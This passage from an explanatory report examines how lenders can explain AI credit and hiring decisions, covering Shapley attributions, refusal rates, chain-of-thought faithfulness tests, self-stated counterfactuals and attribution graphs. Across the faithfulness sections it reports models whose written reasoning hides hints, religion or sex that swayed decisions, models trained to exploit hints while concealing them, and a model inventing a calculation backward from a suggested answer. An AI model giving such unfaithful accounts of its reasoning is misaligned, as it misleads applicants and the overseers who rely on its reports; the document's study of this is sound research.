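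Random outputs cause another problem. The Shapley formula uses most subsets several times, sometimes adding a subset's value and sometimes subtracting it, and the shares add up to the whole gap only because these terms cancel. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) shows that the terms may not cancel if the model gives a different answer each time. One remedy is to query each subset once and reuse the answer, which makes the shares add up and cuts the number of queries from about *n* × 2ⁿ to 2ⁿ. However, a single unusual answer can then distort the result, and the explanation makes the model look less random than it is.

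Naudot and colleagues also consider averaging several answers per subset, but warn that the shares still do not add up. This happens only if the program draws new answers each time the formula uses a subset. A lender can avoid the problem by averaging many answers for each subset once and reusing those averages throughout.

The supplier may also change the model or withdraw it. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) sent one fixed hiring prompt to 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. An employer could likewise keep the same prompt for years while the model behind it changed several times. Since a lender can't archive a model it doesn't hold, it should calculate the explanation when it makes the decision and keep every prompt and answer. A reviewer could later recalculate the shares from these records, but could not test whether a corrected payment date would change the model's answer.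 A lender that needs to allow such tests should use a model it can download and run itself, as AlMarri and colleagues did.

### Explaining a rate of refusal

When the output is partly random, the lender can explain the system's refusal rate for an application. Suppose a hosted language model reads the applicant's three features and answers "approve" or "refuse". The lender runs it 100 times for each combination of her feature values and P's.

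| Features changed from P's values to the applicant's | Refusals in 100 runs |
| --- | --- |
| None (P) | 2 |
| Income | 6 |
| Debt | 10 |
| Months | 30 |
| Income and debt | 22 |
| Income and months | 40 |
| Debt and months | 74 |
| All three (the applicant) | 86 |

The system refuses the applicant 84 percentage points more often than it refuses P. The usual Shapley formula attributes 47 of those points to months, 28 to debt and 9 to income. Each share has a margin of error of about 5 points at 95% confidence, so the order of the reasons is fairly secure. This precision takes 800 queries. With only 10 runs per mixture, the margins would be about 16 points, and the lender couldn't reliably tell whether months or debt mattered more.

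These shares explain why the system tends to refuse her, but not why it refused her in this particular run. The system would approve the same file in about 14% of runs, and nothing about her explains the difference. The lender can reduce the role of chance by fixing the number of runs in advance and following the majority decision. With 11 runs, her chance of refusal rises from 86% to 99.8%. For someone the system refuses about half the time, the majority decision would still be close to random, so a person should decide.

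### Which complex models these methods suit

Some researchers think post-hoc explanation of deep networks is a mistake. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue that if a second model used to explain a black box matched it completely, the black box would already be understandable. They conclude that the explanation is either unfaithful or nobody can know whether it is faithful. They recommend that experts check a system's predictions against real outcomes instead.

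The argument is stronger against surrogates meant to stand in for a whole model than against narrow statements about one case. The statement "With a debt of 25, you would have been approved" needs no surrogate, and a lender can check it with a single query, however many parameters the system has. Verifying predictions is valuable, but it doesn't give a refused applicant the reasons the law requires.

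How well the methods work depends mainly on the inputs and on the lender's access to the model:

| System | What the methods can provide |
| --- | --- |
| Any network or language model with about 20 named features and a stable score | Attributions and counterfactuals that the lender can test, at the cost of hundreds or thousands of queries |
| Tabular foundation model | The same, if the lender archives the examples |
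| Long text in a few meaningful sections | The sections that mattered, and the effect of rewriting a particular statement |
| Long text as separate words | Clues for developers, but not dependable reasons for a refusal |
| Images | Regions to investigate, which may reveal that a network relies on the wrong thing |
| Hosted model with random answers | A rate of refusal and its causes, for as long as the supplier keeps the model unchanged |

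A lender that wants to use a language model on long applications can avoid the hardest cases by using the model only to extract the applicant's income, debt and last missed payment from the file. A formula like version 1 would then calculate the score. The lender could explain the score exactly, and the applicant could check the three extracted facts against her own records.

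## Explaining a language model's decision from its own words or its internal workings

Unlike a scoring formula, a language model can write an explanation of any decision it makes. This takes one extra query instead of the hundreds or thousands required for an attribution, and an applicant can read the result without technical training.

Suppose a lender's language model reads an applicant's file and recommends refusing the loan. The lender can then ask the model for its reasons. If the model wrote out its reasoning before answering, as many current models do, the lender can also read that text, called a chain of thought. Specialists with access to the model's internals can try to trace the calculation that produced the answer. The stated reasons and the chain of thought are both text that the model generated, and either can misdescribe the calculation. A trace comes from the calculation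 itself, but people can understand only part of it.

### How a sensible explanation can be wrong

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from the AI company Anthropic, to add 36 and 59. It answered 95. When they asked how, it wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. But their trace of its computation showed that one part of the network estimated that the sum was near 92, while another computed that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together these gave 95.

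According to the researchers, a model learns to describe arithmetic by imitating people's descriptions, but learns to do it by a separate process. The same could happen with loan decisions. Training data contains many accounts of why banks refuse loans, so a model can write a convincing one whether or not it matches what led to a particular refusal.

Reasoning written before the answer is more likely to reflect how the model reached it, because the model generates the answer from text that includes the reasoning. The reasoning can therefore affect the answer, but it can also omit other influences or defend an answer that the question had already determined. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) examined cases in which the same model gave opposite answers to the same question under different conditions. Pairs of reasoning texts with opposite answers were 96% as similar as pairs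 with matching answers, and only GPT-4o's reasoning clearly changed with its answer. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because two texts about the same question share most of their words, and a single "not" can reverse a conclusion.

A more direct test is to insert an error into the reasoning and see whether it carries through to the answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) uses this test and argues that how much the reasoning influences the answer depends on the task's difficulty. If reasoning matters least on easy questions, it may explain the decision least when an application has one obvious problem.

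### The hint test

The most common test of written reasoning plants a cause and checks whether the model reports it:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different answer.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Count how often the reasoning in those cases acknowledges the hint.

Suppose the lender adds "A senior colleague thinks we should refuse this one" to 100 files that the model had approved, and 30 become refusals. If the reasoning mentions the colleague in 12 of the 30, the acknowledgement rate is 40%. The other 18 applicants would read explanations that cite their debts and incomes, even though these were the same when the model approved their applications.

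Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in 2023. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they showed that suggested answers and patterns in the position of the correct answer could sway models without appearing in their reasoning. Young also reports the results of Anthropic's "Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think" (2025), which used six kinds of hint. When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. When further training rewarded models for exploiting hints, their reasoning mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

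Young then tested 12 open-weight models, meaning models that anyone can download, including several released in late 2025 and early 2026. They answered 498 multiple-choice questions with and without hints, and switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times. Their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, ranging from 39.7% for the worst model to 89.9% for the best. The number of parameters a model used explained little of the difference. The kind of hint mattered more:

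| What the hint claimed | Reasoning that acknowledged it |
| --- | --- |
| The model had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believed this answer | 53.9% |
| A data tag gave this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expected this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone had obtained this answer by breaking into the answer key | 79.4% |

These figures don't show that models have become more open since 2025. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here, nearly twice its earlier result, and Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a more generous judge and possible changes to the model. The results also depend heavily on the judging method. The figures above come from a language model's judgments. A second procedure, which searched for key phrases first, gave an overall rate of 82.6%, and a rate of 97.3% instead of 53.9% for the professor hint. Qwen3.5-27B ranked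 seventh under the first method and first under the second.

Young also searched the reasoning and the final answers separately for words related to the hint. These words appeared in the reasoning about 87.5% of the time but in the answers only 28.6% of the time. For OpenAI's open model, GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young infers that the models suppress the information, but the prompt asked them to select one option, so there was little need to discuss the hint in a short reply. Either way, a lender that keeps only the final answer discards most of the evidence about what influenced that answer.

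Even when a model acknowledges a hint, the rest of its reasoning may be uninformative. In another hint experiment, *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) found that a model gave the suggested answer 95% of the time with the hint and 37% without it. In most cases, no single reasoning step critically affected the answer, even one that mentioned the hint. The hint seems to have settled the answer before the reasoning began.

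### Loan and hiring decisions without a planted hint

Real applications contain details that should not affect the decision. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) introduces a program that looks for such details. A language model reads a few applications and proposes factors that might matter. For each factor, the program writes two versions of each application, one with the factor and one without, and compares the decisions. It reports the factor if the approval rates differ significantly and the reasoning cites the factor in at most 30% of the pairs with different decisions.

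Claude Sonnet 4 refused one loan application and approved another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Its reasoning called the ratio of debt to income an insurmountable concern in the refusal, but in the approval it treated the same ratio as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness. Over 2,500 synthetic applications, the model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. Where the decision differed, its reasoning cited religion only 12.4% of the time.

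In the hiring task, several of the seven models favoured women or people with names associated with Black Americans, usually by 3 to 5 points, but their reasoning did not mention sex or race. In many other combinations of model and factor, the reasoning mentioned the factor, so the program did not report it.

The average effects are better evidence than any single pair of decisions. The program collected one decision for each version of an application, so some pairs may have differed by chance, and in those cases an explanation that left out religion would have been accurate. But chance alone can't explain a consistent advantage for one group. Some applicants therefore received financial reasons for decisions that depended on their religion, and nobody could tell which applicants these were by reading the reasoning.

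### Using explanations to predict decisions

The best evidence in favour of models' own explanations comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They object that hint tests are informative only when the hint sways the model, which happens less often with better models. Their alternative starts from the idea that a faithful explanation should help someone predict what the model will do in similar cases.

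They gave 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, descriptions of real cases, such as patients who might have heart disease and employees who might resign. Each model gave a decision and an explanation. Five other language models then predicted its decision on a similar case that differed in one or two features, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

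score = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictors are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the explanation has removed 9 of every 30 errors, a score of 30%. Over 7,000 pairs of cases, every model's explanations helped, with scores from 11% to 37%. The average score was highest for predicting diabetes, at 42.8%, and lowest for moral dilemmas, at 6.0%.

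Mayne, Kang and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The predictors then did slightly worse, which suggests that a model's explanation contains some information about that model that explanations from other families lack. But across the five model families, the replacement explanations still achieved 88% to 95% of the original explanations' score, so most of the benefit came from what any capable model could have guessed about the case.

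Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the second case wrong after reading them. For the larger models, the rate was around 7%. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men when swerving would have killed four women, and explained that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. Nothing in the first explanation suggested that sex mattered.

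Explanations that are good on average are not enough for an applicant, who receives only one and can't tell whether it is misleading. The predictors were also language models, so the study doesn't show that people would predict decisions better. Its cases concern health, income and employment, but the researchers made them by turning a few recorded features into short descriptions. Decisions based on a doctor's notes or a full loan file would be harder to explain.

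### Counterfactuals that a model states about itself

The lender can also ask the model what would have changed its decision. The answer is easier to check than a stated reason, because the lender can submit the changed application in a new conversation.

In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested whether such statements are true and whether the changes they describe are as small as possible. They asked seven models to make yes-or-no predictions about income, house prices and heart disease, using two to four features. Each task had fewer than 2,000 possible cases, so they could run every case and find the smallest change that reversed each prediction.

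When the researchers asked language models for a counterfactual, it almost always reversed the model's prediction, but it usually changed far more than necessary. Counterfactuals from OpenAI's o3 worked every time, yet to make a house worth more than $1.5 million, o3 proposed the largest house in the data in 46% of cases, with four floors, four bathrooms, five bedrooms and 10,000 square feet. When the researchers asked for the smallest possible change, the models often changed too little. On the income task, the share of counterfactuals that worked fell from 97% to 36%. Across all the tasks, models found the exact smallest change in 3% of cases without that instruction and 15% with it.

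If version 1 could generate text, the first kind of answer might be "You would have been approved with an income of 200". That is true, but 200 is more than double the 95 she needs. The second kind might be "You would have been approved with an income of 45", which is false, because that income would score 460 and she would be refused again.

The reasoning models compared distances almost perfectly, so poor arithmetic doesn't explain the failures. When the researchers reworded the income question 50 times for one model, 91% of its failed counterfactuals failed under every wording, so random variation doesn't explain them either. In a sample of 30 reasoning texts, another model, DeepSeek-R1 70B, never tried to predict its own answer and often referred to an external model instead. Telling it to predict its own behavior raised its success rate only from 21% to 23%. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues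 suggest that ordinary training never rewards a model for predicting what it would do in a separate conversation.

In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) had ten models from two families edit film reviews and pairs of sentences to reverse the models' own classifications. The success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues saw no clear link with general ability, but their smallest model had 27 billion parameters, while this study started at 1 billion. Both results could hold if size helps mainly among small models. The newer study also measured only how close the edited text was to the original, not whether the edit was the smallest possible, because nobody can list every possible review.

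Kalyvas and colleagues also asked the model to identify its key reasons before editing the text. The edits became smaller and better matched the passages that people had marked as important. But they reversed the model's decision less often, so a reviewer who judged the edits by appearance would have chosen the less faithful method.

A lender can still use these statements as a starting point. If a statement gives an income of 200 and a query confirms that this changes the decision, the lender can query the midpoint between 40 and 200, then keep halving the range that contains the boundary. For version 1, about eight queries would reach 95. This method assumes that the decision changes only once between 40 and 200, which is true of version 1 but may not be true of a language model.

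### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph is a diagram of the steps inside a language model that led from one prompt to one output. Lindsey and colleagues studied Claude 3.5 Haiku this way. The difficulty is that a single neuron usually takes part in many unrelated calculations, so a list of active neurons explains very little. Their method has four stages:

1. Train a replacement model. It imitates part of the original network using 30 million "features", few of which are active at once. In this setting, a feature is not an input such as income but an internal signal that often corresponds to a recognisable concept, such as Texas.
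2. Run the prompt and calculate how strongly each active feature increases or decreases the others and the output. These links form the graph.
3. Remove the weak links, and group related features by hand.
4. Suppress or replace a group of features in the original model and check that the output changes as the graph predicts.

The last stage is essential because the first three describe the replacement, not the original model. For each prompt, the researchers add error terms that contain whatever the features failed to capture. As *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out, these terms make the replacement match the original exactly on that prompt. For example, a replacement for version 1 with no penalty rule would give the applicant 510 points. An error term of −60 would bring the total to the correct 450 but leave the penalty unexplained.

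In the simplest published example, the prompt is "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model completes it with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activate features that promote naming a capital, which combine with the Texas features to produce "Austin". The Dallas features also promote "Austin" more directly. To check the graph, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland. The output changed to "Sacramento", so the model did use the state as an intermediate step.

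They also traced the model's answer to a medical prompt, which described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with abdominal pain, a headache and high blood pressure, and asked which other symptom to check for. The model answered "visual disturbances". Features for pregnancy and blood pressure had activated features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication that the prompt did not mention, and those had activated features for its other symptoms. When they suppressed the preeclampsia features, the most likely answer became decreased appetite, which fits a disorder of the bile ducts or gallbladder. This was a textbook case, and the researchers warn that it does not justify relying on a model's medical answers without an expert. No one appears to have published an attribution graph of a lending or hiring decision.

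A graph can also show that a model's written reasoning misrepresents how it reached its answer. In one case, a user suggested an answer to a problem involving a cosine the model could not compute, and the model wrote out a calculation that arrived at that answer. The graph showed that the model had worked backwards from the suggestion to find an intermediate number that would produce it. When the researchers changed the suggestion, the written calculation changed to match.

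The method is far from routine use. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples are successes that cover only a small part of what the model does. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the work takes a few hours per prompt, even for prompts of only tens of words. At three hours per refusal, a lender that refused 1,000 people a month would need about 20 full-time specialists, and most of the graphs might explain little.

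The graphs also have gaps that matter when an applicant is refused. They take as given which parts of the text the model attended to, so they can't show why it relied on one sentence and ignored another. They are also poor at explaining why something did not happen. Lindsey and colleagues could not tell from a graph alone why a model had failed to reject a dangerous request, because the relevant features were barely active. The same difficulty arises when an applicant asks why good evidence in her file didn't help her.

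Later work has extended the method and begun to automate it. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applied it to a small model that handles images as well as text, but human experts still had to work out the final diagram. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses a language model to label and group the features, which could remove much of the manual work. The test covered 15 existing graphs from one model, and the program does not take into account where in the prompt each feature occurs. Even with these extensions, the method is still far from being able to handle a loan file of several pages.

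### Do these explanations survive an update?

If the lender replaces its language model, it can still ask the new model why the old one refused the applicant, but the new model will write an explanation for a decision it did not make.

In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 8 billion parameters to predict how its answer would change if they removed a hint or another cue. All the training examples described the model's behaviour before this training, but the training itself changed that behaviour somewhat. Where the old and new behaviour differed, the model's explanations matched the new behaviour 79% of the time for questions with hints, 82% for judgements about personal disputes and 63% for requests it might refuse. The explanations continued to match the model's behaviour when the researchers trained it on other material at the same time.

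This happened only when the training also kept the model's behaviour close to the original. Without that restriction, the explanations matched the old behaviour better than the new. The experiments tested small models with one type of cue at a time, so they don't show that an ordinary model's explanations will match its new behaviour after an ordinary update. Even if they did, they would describe the wrong version of the model when an applicant asks about an old refusal.

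Studies of other training methods have not settled the question. In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) made explanations more faithful on three tasks, with signs that the improvement carried over to tasks not used in training. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) evaluated its results against the model's decisions from before training, and did not measure how much the model's behaviour had changed since. Neither study of self-stated counterfactuals tested them on a later version of the model.

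No study appears to have tested whether attribution graphs persist across versions either. There is reason to doubt that they do, because the replacement model imitates one particular network. If a lender kept using it after an update, the error terms would absorb the mismatch, so the graph would still reproduce the new model's output exactly, but its features would explain less of that output. When Lindsey and colleagues studied a specially trained version of a model, they trained a new replacement for it.

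When the lender archives the prompt and answer for each decision, it should therefore save the written reasoning with them.

### What to give the applicant

Requested reasons have a large advantage over an attribution because people can read them and ask follow-up questions. They can also express a combination, such as "your debt would have mattered less without the recent missed payment", that a list of shares conceals. But a false reason reads just as well as a true one. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a study of written explanations for credit scores, warns that fluency makes an unfounded explanation more persuasive. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) treats a model's stated reasons as unverified claims and compares them with SHAP. This is sensible, although SHAP values can conflict with a true statement if they are calculated from a different reference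 case.

A more direct check is to change the input the model cited as its reason and run the model again. The hosted language model in the earlier example refused the applicant in 86 of 100 runs. It refused in 22 runs with P's payment history in place of hers, and in 74 with P's income. The lender could therefore confirm an explanation that named her missed payment as the main problem, but should not send her one that named her income. The test needs many runs because, as *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes, the same input can produce different answers and explanations, and even deleting a comma can change the result.

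Written reasoning is more useful to someone contesting a decision, because the model produced it before anyone knew there would be a dispute, so it wasn't written to defend the refusal. Reasoning that cites the applicant's religion is a strong reason for a review, but the applicant learns very little if religion isn't mentioned, given how often reasoning left out factors that affected loan decisions. A lender should keep the reasoning for reviewers but not rely on it as proof that the decision was proper.

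An attribution graph could reveal an influence that the model's own explanation leaves out, and researchers can test the graph by intervening in the model, which gives it more support than plausibility alone. But the method requires specialist labour and access to the model's internals, and it doesn't work on every prompt. For now, it suits an investigation into how a system works, or perhaps a single important dispute, rather than explanation letters to thousands of applicants.

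European law requires an account of the principles "actually applied", and a language model's own statement does not establish what those were. The lender can let the model draft the letter if the lender then removes every reason that fails the test and every counterfactual that does not reverse the decision.
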